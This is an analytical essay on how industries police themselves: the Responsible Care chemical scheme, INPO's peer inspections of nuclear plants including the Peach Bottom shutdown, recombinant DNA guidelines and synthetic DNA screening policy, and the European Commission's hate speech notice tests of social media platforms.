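The association gradually tightened the scheme. At first, only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to fully implement the codes, and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them.

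Members could also volunteer for an outside review, and by July 2000 about half had done so. The reviewers checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the association announced compulsory certification in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Independent auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. By 2002 federal and state rules covered about 75% of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988, so the old codes no longer committed members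 to much beyond what the law required.

Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, and neither detected an improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the finished version of the earlier draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. Plants report emissions every year, so a large effect on emissions should have been easier to detect.

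King had expected better. In his article for the Tuck School of Business, he welcomed the association's move to outside verification and discipline and thought it had helped. He cited evidence that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the scheme had raised chemical companies' share prices. But he published the research on management systems in 2005, the year certification began, so it can't show what certification did. Higher share prices show that investors were reassured, which could have happened even if the plants were no safer.

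The most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the company could set modest ones. Meyer and Rowan would have expected such results from an inspection of procedures. Yet Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, and Vidovic and colleagues mention two careful studies in which plants with ISO 14001 certification cut their pollution more than others. Audits of management systems may therefore help in some settings, although adding an auditor to the existing Responsible Care scheme made no measurable difference.

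### How nuclear operators inspect each other

INPO was created after the Three Mile Island accident on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies that run nuclear plants fund it and are its members. Three decades later, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months on behalf of just 26 companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

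An inspection team that includes staff from other companies' plants watches people at work and compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives. It then presents its findings to the plant owner's most senior executives and rates the plant on a scale where 5 is the worst. INPO returns sooner to plants with poor ratings. It keeps the ratings from the public but reads them out when the industry's chief executives meet, so the head of a company with a poorly rated plant hears the rating in front of the peers whose opinions may matter most.

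An insurer and a federal regulator add weight to the ratings. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited would insure one company only if INPO sent the insurer every inspection report. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to shut down. In one case, they say, the NRC made its own inspection and closed the plant.

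The standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, credits INPO with a surprising transformation of nuclear safety. The title refers to the nuclear companies' belief, after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a direct interest in how its weakest competitor trained its operators, and good reason to send its own experts to help. Rees emphasises a common professional morality and peer pressure, but he also calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox draw on his work to list other advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and because government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, a member that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

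In 2010 INPO's chief executive and Zack Pate, one of his predecessors, told the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They may have been right, but all American operators joined INPO, which left no similar plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in industries with few companies. The NRC was also tightening its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and the accident had frightened operators everywhere. INPO, the NRC or the accident itself could explain a fall in accidents or emergency shutdowns in those years.

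INPO's success could weaken the outside supervision that supports it. In a letter to a senator, the campaign group Retire Nine Mile One (1990) complained that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring, including safety evaluations, to a body the utilities paid for.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's influence failed in its best-documented test, at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant and owned it jointly with other utilities. Austin (1988), a letter from the company to the NRC, encloses a history of the case that Pate, then INPO's president, had written for the company's directors.

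| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO inspectors find performance declining and warn the company's two most senior executives |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its worst rating, 5, and Pate tells the chief executive that standards are "unacceptably low" |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the same two executives privately after operators mishandle the reactor's control rods |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises management in its own assessment and summons the chief executive to Washington |
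| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO inspects the closed plant and returns it to 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board and asks the company to send copies to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's other owners |
| April 1988 | The company gives the NRC a comprehensive recovery plan |

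The NRC acted on reports about the operators. Stello (1988) says in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that investigators had confirmed operators sometimes slept or left the control room area unattended. The company's interviews produced further allegations, including video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown. Its notes from the December 1984 inspection describe managers who were unwilling to confront poor work and who expected their superiors to overrule them if they tried. Because INPO wrote these notes at the time, they are stronger evidence than Pate's later account, which he had an interest in making favourable to INPO. However, INPO's inspectors did not catch the operators sleeping, and they had raised the plant's rating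 less than six months before the shutdown. Engineers from General Electric, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, raised the alarm. They told the utility's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing changed.

The executives took criticism badly throughout. After the shutdown they asked INPO to assemble a panel of industry advisers, then sent their first recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. When INPO's team presented another list of problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised the company. The NRC later noted that the company's first response to the shutdown had not acknowledged how deep the problems went, and that a full response came only after considerable prodding from the agency and other outsiders.

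Peer pressure worked slowly here, but so did the regulator's persuasion. The NRC's chairman had met the chief executive in November 1986 with no more success than Pate. Neither the insurer's access to INPO's reports nor the poor ratings produced adequate changes. Even after the plant closed, a satisfactory plan took a year, and by then the company was hiring managers from outside. The lower steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid existed, but these executives didn't take them seriously, perhaps because nobody had yet penalized them for ignoring one.

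Peach Bottom shows that a company's peers can identify a serious problem, explain it repeatedly to the people in charge and still be unable to make them fix it. One case cannot show how often peer pressure fails, and failures like this one are easier to find than successes. There is a large public record of Peach Bottom because the NRC shut the plant down. If another company quietly replaced its managers after a bad rating, INPO's confidentiality would have kept that from the public.

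### The two schemes side by side

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 members in the late 1990s, with many more chemical makers outside | 26 around 2011, with no operators outside |
| Who could see a poor performer | Anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but at first other members could not see how it was following the codes | Inspectors, other chief executives and sometimes the insurer and the regulator, but not the public |
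| Shared fate | A disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation | A disaster could threaten every company's permission to run reactors |
| Competition | Members competed with each other and with non-members | Regulation limited competition |
| Regulator | Existing laws covered part of the codes, and no agency enforced the rest | The NRC could close a plant |
| Usual response to poor work | Offers of help and private pressure | Poor ratings, repeat inspections and appeals to senior executives |

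Nearly every condition favoured INPO, so comparing it with Responsible Care can't show which condition mattered most. King and Lenox emphasise enforceable sanctions, while Rees gives more weight to a sense of common fate and professional duty. Peach Bottom supports King and Lenox's view for companies that resist change, though Rees could still be right about the majority, which were willing to change. INPO's good record is also less well established than Responsible Care's poor record on pollution. The account of INPO's success is convincing, but it rests on history and expert judgement rather than comparisons between thousands of plants.

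The American association of chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals, is a third case, and it enforced its code without a regulator like the NRC behind it. Nash reports that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have their policies checked, and later nine more for refusing site inspections. The distributors were willing to be strict with each other because their suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care obliged chemical makers to check the companies that handled their products, and a distributor that failed could lose its supply.

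In interviews at 16 chemical companies, researchers found that all had begun auditing the companies that carried their products, although they differed widely in how seriously they took the codes in their own plants. It was evidently easier to impose standards on a business partner than on a fellow member. A supplier can stop doing business with a careless distributor without anyone's permission, whereas a trade association that expels a member loses the member's fees and any influence over it. Nash found no studies of whether the distributors' stricter scheme had made them safer.

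The people who later cited INPO as a model did not suggest that it could replace a regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the spill commission, said the commission might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

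## Case histories from biotechnology: the 1974 research pause and the screening of DNA orders

Biotechnology never had an equivalent of the NRC. When outsiders had some influence over its scientists and companies, it was usually because they funded the research or bought the DNA. Neither of the two cases below has a comparison group, so most of the evidence comes from the order of events. For example, we can rule out a grant condition that began in 1976 as the cause of what scientists did in 1974, or a customer's demand as the cause of a rule that suppliers had already adopted.

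### The 1974 pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to make bacteria produce human insulin, but they worried that somebody might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that caused disease.

Scientists themselves raised concerns about recombinant DNA research. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), describes how participants at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In July 1974 the panel published a request that scientists postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. It also called for an international conference, and for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American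 funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

About 150 scientists attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended stricter precautions for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists relied on informed guesses to decide how strict the precautions should be, because nobody knew the real risks.

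Professional norms explain the pause better than the alternatives. NIH had not yet attached conditions to its grants. The first hearing on genetic engineering in Johnson's chronology took place two months after Asilomar, and serious bills did not come until 1977. Scientists may still have hoped to act before politicians did, because they could have feared legislation before anyone drafted it.

The pause was not a hard test of those norms, though, because it covered only some experiments, lasted about seven months, and left scientists free to do other work. There were also no inspectors, so the absence of known breaches is weak evidence that everyone complied.

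### Guidelines backed by grants

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 to govern the research it supported, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could withhold money from a scientist who ignored them. Companies that paid for their own research faced no such penalty, although Johnson reports that most decided to comply.

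Congress also considered binding the companies. A government lawyer explained in a letter to universities that the administration's bill would make researchers register projects before starting them, whether their funding was public or private (Latker, in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*). Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977, some continuing into 1978. One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A narrower bill in 1980 would have required anyone not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

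Some states and cities passed their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, adopted an ordinance in 1977 after a panel of residents had studied the risks. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it.

Three incidents show how well the grant condition worked. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using biological material that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the result when they realised their mistake, and they later repeated the work with certified material, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). The laboratory's directors announced the success at a press conference in May without mentioning the earlier breach. The Crimson published its report in October.

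In the second incident, Charles Thomas, a professor at Harvard Medical School, did not file a required safety agreement by the deadline of 15 November 1977. NIH noticed only after a campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund, asked it to investigate whether his research had broken the guidelines. NIH then barred him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA work, as *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reported. It restored the funding in 1978. By then everyone involved looked "relatively innocent", Hays wrote in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*.

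The most serious case involved Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who wanted to treat severe blood diseases by inserting new genes into patients' cells. He asked a UCLA committee for permission in May 1979. In July 1980, still without a decision, he treated patients in Israel and Italy. His proposals there did not mention recombinant DNA, but he used it because he thought it would improve the chances of success. The Israeli committee had asked UCLA and NIH whether the experiment came under the American guidelines. When Cline got home, he learned that UCLA had turned him down because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

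NIH withheld $162,283 due to Cline for a separate mouse study. It also required him to get its approval before future work on human subjects or with recombinant DNA, and arranged for reviewers of his later grant applications to see a report of what he had done. Cline appealed, complaining that UCLA's committee was slow. He also argued that ordinary DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover, would have had much the same biological effect. The government's Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*.

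The case shows that a funding condition can apply to research the funder did not pay for. Cline had paid for the experiments on patients with non-federal money, but by then the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by an institution that received NIH support, so they still applied to him. NIH could also choose among penalties of different severity, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But it acted slowly, deciding to cut off the grant about eighteen months after the experiments.

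### Norms, laws or money

After 1976, the funding condition is the best-documented mechanism for making university scientists follow the rules, because NIH imposed penalties. It did not prevent every breach, and in Thomas's case NIH acted only after a campaign group prompted it. Professional norms probably still mattered, since a university committee cannot watch every experiment, but Cline's conduct shows they can fail when a scientist believes a rule is delaying a treatment.

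Some scientists wanted to rely on norms alone. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties, which NIH's advisory committee discussed in April 1981. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then many people thought the early fears had been exaggerated, but the committee evidently still saw some value in a penalty. It may have acted partly to reassure the public.

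Fear of legislation is a more plausible motive for companies, because the bills would have ended their exemption. If that fear was their only reason for complying, they should have lost interest once the bills died. But Johnson still described most of them as compliant in July 1982, more than two years after the last major bill.

By then, however, the rules required much less. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used one laboratory strain of *E. coli*. NIH relaxed the rules for many of these experiments in 1980 and exempted research with the strain in July 1981. Companies may have kept their promise mainly because it had become easy to keep. Outsiders also had fewer ways to discover a breach at a company, because there was no grant agreement for a campaign group to ask about. The companies' good record therefore doesn't show whether they acted from fear, conscience or convenience, or whether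 they would have followed strict rules if that meant losing a product.

### Two codes for synthetic DNA

By the 2000s, scientists could order a gene from a company by typing its sequence into a website, instead of extracting it from an organism. Scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so a supplier could unknowingly help someone make a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is.

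Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, described the industry's early screening efforts in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Blue Heron Biotechnology, a supplier near Seattle, began by checking customers and added sequence screening after the 2001 anthrax letters. When its software flagged an order, an expert investigated. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a deadly haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron judged the order legitimate, presumably for a vaccine, and filled it. By then the company had found many pathogen sequences in orders but no customer with bad intentions.

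Seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies started another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in 2007 and spent more than a year drafting a code of conduct.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed a cheaper standard. A computer would check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, and no human expert would review the matches. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the IASB code, called the dispute a "standards war that is a race to the bottom".

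He was wrong about the direction. The two companies had backed off by September, and in November the IASB finished its code, which required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess each match. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that few other companies would commit themselves at the meeting. Two weeks later DNA2.0, GENEART, Blue Heron and two other large suppliers announced their own group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol also required human review of suspicious matches. Members had to refuse orders for a complete virus or working toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents, report suspicious customers to the authorities, and keep records for eight years.

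Tucker found the two codes almost identical in substance. The large companies had accepted human review but not the IASB's way of running the scheme, which gave technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to them. They had also written their protocol in private, which worried smaller suppliers.

The IASB intended to certify companies every year and was considering testing them with fake orders. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American association of engineering biologists, reports that IGSC applicants must show that they can screen orders, but do not have to repeat the test once they are members. The stricter screening standard won, but under the IGSC, whose checks on its members are weaker than those the IASB had planned.

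### Why the stricter standard won

In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer attributes the success of private standards to large buyers. He compares synthetic DNA with coffee, dolphin-safe tuna, fisheries, lumber and food processing, and argues that big retailers and manufacturers in these industries can impose rules on their suppliers around the world.

A drug company might care about DNA screening because it depends on synthetic genes for research. In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, in *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a disaster would expose the supplier to lawsuits and might lead governments to regulate the technology so heavily that the supplier's customers lost future products. Customers therefore have reason to insist on strong screening before anything goes wrong. They can also put pressure on a supplier with high fixed costs, because it can't easily afford to lose a large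 account.

The best evidence of commercial pressure to screen is that AstraZeneca, a large drug maker, already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines when Tucker wrote in 2010. Maurer remarked that compliance isn't voluntary if companies comply because they couldn't otherwise compete. Chemical distributors similarly enforced their code because their suppliers demanded it, but the pressure on DNA suppliers came from buyers.

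One customer is weak evidence for the theory, and it is unclear whether AstraZeneca made its demand before DNA2.0 and GENEART changed their minds. Maurer had inside knowledge of the dispute, but he was also on one side of it. There are also simpler explanations. GENEART and Blue Heron told Lok that their practices were already close to the IASB code, so the stricter standard required little change. *Nature* had also reported on the dispute in early September 2009, around the time that DNA2.0 and GENEART backed down, and it would have been embarrassing to defend a weaker safeguard against bioterrorism in public.

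Fear of imminent regulation is a weaker explanation. A federal advisory board had recommended compulsory screening in 2006, but officials chose voluntary guidelines, partly to avoid putting American suppliers at a disadvantage. The health department's draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (HHS, 2009), appeared on 27 November, after both industry codes. It recommended that companies flag an order of more than 200 base pairs (the units of double-stranded DNA) if the sequence was more similar to something on the government's list than to anything else. This test would have missed the SARS virus, which officials had left off the list to avoid hindering research.

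At a workshop in January 2010, critics called the government's draft guidance weaker than either industry code. One participant warned that companies which had wanted cheaper screening would adopt the draft's standard and others would follow to stay competitive. The government issued its final guidance later that year, and *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reports that the IGSC's procedures went further. If the companies had wanted only to satisfy officials, they could have done less. As Engelhardt and Maurer suppose, they may still have feared that an attack could lead to a harsh law. To prevent that law, they would need screening that worked.

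### A promise that became more expensive

In 2010 Tucker thought suppliers had little reason to cheat. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, and the illicit market was too small to support a company. Orders for pathogen sequences made up only about 1% of the business.

The price of DNA then fell much faster than the cost of screening it. In a hypothetical example, an average screening cost of $5 per order would be 0.5% of a $1,000 order but 5% of a $100 one. DiEuliis and colleagues warned in 2017 that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. Most of the cost of screening came from ambiguous orders, which a highly trained person had to judge.

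The consortium survived this pressure and had 11 members in 2017, including companies from China and South Korea that had joined in the previous two years. This counts in favour of the commitment, because members had a growing reason to leave, but it doesn't show that they screened as carefully as before. Because retests weren't compulsory, a member could cut its expert staff or ignore more matches without the others finding out. Only test orders from outsiders would reveal this.

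The IGSC's share of the market is also uncertain. In ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, its five founders said they had about 80% of the world's capacity. DiEuliis and colleagues gave the same figure for 11 members, and a later IGSC statement, carried by SynBioBeta, said the group had "grown to represent approximately 80%". People seem to be repeating the figure rather than regularly measuring it, although the share could have stayed level if the rest of the market had grown equally fast.

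*Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened. That estimate may have been derived by subtracting the old market-share figure from 100%. EBRC concluded more cautiously that most synthetic DNA probably comes from companies that follow the guidance or the protocol, but that a "nontrivial amount" does not.

It is even harder to tell whether screening has prevented any harm. In 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues listed basic facts that nobody knew, such as how many orders suppliers flagged, how many they reported to the authorities, and whether screening deterred anyone. No attack with mail-order DNA is known, which is reassuring, but that would probably also be true if nobody had tried one.

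### From voluntary screening to a funding rule

Policy followed the path that NIH had taken with recombinant DNA, but more slowly. In 2010 Tucker suggested that governments could require the scientists they funded to buy from suppliers that screened orders. The federal advisory board had recommended something similar, but the government had still not adopted it in 2017. A 2024 framework made buying from such suppliers a condition of life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this history as a series of reactive steps by companies and government.

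| Rules | Who has to follow them | Check on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Companies that choose to join | A demonstration on joining, with no compulsory retest |
| US guidance, 2010 | Nobody | None |
| US framework, 2024 | Scientists with federal life sciences funding, when they buy DNA or machines that make it | Mainly the supplier's own word |
| US policy, November 2026 | The same scientists | Government standards, verified screening systems and test attacks |

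The 2026 policy backs the promise with far more checks and requirements. According to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA) with a verified system, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

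Penalties fall on the buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit NTI, says that a buyer who violates the policy could lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against their whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their scientists order. Suppliers have a commercial reason to qualify, because those left off the list will lose their federally funded customers. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so it is too early to know how many suppliers will qualify or whether NIST will catch those that fall short.

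It also leaves large gaps. Companies, private laboratories and individuals that take no federal research money can still buy from anyone. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may well screen everybody, though they don't have to.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes other weaknesses that experts saw in the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, noted that the policy applies only in the United States. It covers new benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA and which must refuse jobs that a verified system has not approved. For the many machines already in use, it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders shorter than the 50-letter threshold. Drew Endy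 of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, because Congress has not made it law.

### Do companies that screen want to bind their rivals?

On 3 June 2026, more than 15 years after the IGSC began, researchers and executives asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The chief executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as did the chair of the IGSC's board and the chief technology officer of ATUM (formerly DNA2.0). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and list of names.

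One explanation is that companies that already pay for screening want their competitors to pay too. Ansa's chief executive, Gammack, wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a supplier that skips it "may win the order". He asked for suppliers to compete on equal terms. The motive resembles DuPont's interest in tighter rules on CFCs.

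If this is the main reason, demands for a law should have grown as screening took a larger share of the price. The timing broadly fits, but suppliers were asking for government involvement before prices had fallen so far. According to Bionity's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government* (2009), the IASB said in December 2009 that industry associations had requested the American guidance. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* reported that Markus Fischer, the chief author of the IASB's code, expected legislation to follow "once the field matures". Advances in AI also made the danger seem more urgent by 2026, which would have increased support for a law whatever screening cost.

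Companies that wanted only to burden rivals would probably also ask for rules that they already meet. Gammack went further, calling for audits, penalties, and software that can recognise a dangerous function in a sequence unlike any known pathogen. These would impose new costs on Ansa too, though a well-equipped company might find them easier to bear than a small competitor would. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that an industry bends the rules to suit itself. A better test would be whether established suppliers supported a rule that cost them more than it cost their rivals.

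The bill that Gammack supports would at least cover the right competitors. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, wherever it is based, and would provide for audits and test attacks. The November policy only partly meets his demand, because suppliers that skip screening can keep their private customers.

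Rivalry is therefore a motive for these companies, though probably not their only one. It explains why they want a law better than it explains why they screened for so many years without one, when some competitors were avoiding the cost. Pressure from customers, fear of liability and a belief that screening was right are more plausible reasons for those years of screening, but there is too little evidence to rank them.

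Rivalry doesn't explain the AI executives' signatures either, because their companies don't sell DNA. A screening law would cost them almost nothing, and it might limit what a malicious user could do with a chatbot's advice. They may sincerely think the law is necessary, as many biologists with no product to sell do. But their support for a binding rule on another industry is weak evidence that they would accept an expensive one on their own.

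## Tests by outsiders: hate speech notices and DNA orders

Much of the evidence on DNA screening comes from suppliers describing their own practices. An outsider can learn more by placing an order as an ordinary customer and recording whether the supplier ships it. Researchers at MIT did this with 38 suppliers in 2023. Campaign groups have run similar tests on social media companies since 2016, reporting hateful posts as ordinary users and recording what the companies did.

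These tests measure conduct, so a company can't pass just by having a well-written policy. This makes them a good way to catch the policies adopted for display that Meyer and Rowan described. But the tester sees only what the company did and has to guess why. When a post stays up, a moderator may have judged it lawful, misunderstood the language or never looked at it.

### Seven rounds of hate speech notices

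Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on the EU's hate speech code in May 2016. The Commission's factsheet *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) lists their main commitments. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. They would judge each post against their own rules and, if necessary, against national laws on inciting violence or hatred.

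*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) explains how the Commission checked this. For about six weeks at a time, campaign groups and a few public bodies reported posts that they believed were illegal, at first posing as regular users. If the company ignored a notice, they reported the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations that the platform has given a direct line. They sent the outcomes to the Commission, which published the results by company. The design closely resembled one that a German group, jugendschutz.net, had used to test Facebook, Twitter and YouTube earlier in 2016.

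| Fieldwork | Results published | Organisations | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2016 | Dec 2016 | 12 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| Mar–May 2017 | June 2017 | 34 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | Jan 2018 | 35 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | Feb 2019 | 39 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| Nov–Dec 2019 | June 2020 | 39 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
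| Mar–Apr 2021 | Oct 2021 | 35 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| Mar–May 2022 | Nov 2022 | 36 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The peak is usually dated to 2020 because the Commission released those figures on 22 June of that year, as Agence Europe reported. But the groups sent the notices in November and December 2019, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. The peak therefore came before the pandemic, which matters for explaining the later decline.

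The companies had promised only to review a majority of notices within a day. On average they still did so in 2022, so their decline in performance was not a clear breach.

### Why the results improved

Five months after signing the code, the companies were still short of their target. They were reviewing 40% of notices within a day, and Twitter was reviewing only 23.5%. The Commission then published the results, naming each company, and by the next round of tests, which began in March 2017, the removal rate had doubled.

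The sample had also changed, from nine countries to 24, but the rate rose steeply even where the same organisation did the testing. In Italy, the national anti-discrimination office sent all the notices in both rounds. Platforms removed 3.6% of the posts it reported in 2016 and 81.7% in 2017. For the Austrian group ZARA, the figure rose from 11.4% to 76.1%. These testers may have learned to choose clearer cases, and the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017) says that cooperation with the companies was producing better notices. Better notices probably do not account for most of such a large rise.

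Fear of legislation is a more serious rival to publicity as an explanation. The same factsheet mentioned work towards minimum EU requirements for handling notices, and in June 2017 Germany's parliament passed a law that threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they mishandled complaints about illegal posts. Both came before the third round, when the share of notices reviewed within a day rose from 51.4% to 81.7%. They explain the earlier jump in removals less well, because it came before the German law passed and was very large in Italy and Austria, where that law would not apply. Still, the German government had already published its bill, and a company hiring moderators for Germany might have improved its procedures everywhere. The dates suggest that publicity helped, but they aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the threat of law.

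Publicity did not improve every measure. The Commission also published how often each company told users what it had done about their notices. YouTube did so for 20.7% of notices in spring 2017, 20.8% later that year and 24.6% in 2018, when Facebook did so for more than 90%. Twitter's removal rate stopped rising after 2017, even though the Commission kept reporting it as the lowest of the big three.

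| Share of reported posts removed | Late 2016 | Spring 2017 | Late 2017 | Late 2018 | Spring 2021 | Spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28.3% | 66.5% | 79.8% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| YouTube | 48.5% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 58.8% | 90.4% |
| Twitter | 19.1% | 37.4% | 45.7% | 43.5% | 49.8% | 45.4% |

Twitter did become much faster, reviewing 88.3% of notices within a day by 2018. The code set a numerical target only for speed, and the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018) reports that all three companies had met it by the third round. Being named seems to have mattered most where a company had made a specific promise that outsiders could measure.

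### Why the results got worse

The pandemic began between the 2019 and 2021 tests. The Commission also proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in that period, in December 2020, to give platforms binding duties on illegal content. EU negotiators agreed on its text in April 2022, while the groups were sending notices for the seventh round. The timing fits the theory that companies ease off once a law is coming regardless of what they do. Pingen (2021) notes in *Commission*, a legal news report on the sixth round, that the Commission was by then calling for more binding rules.

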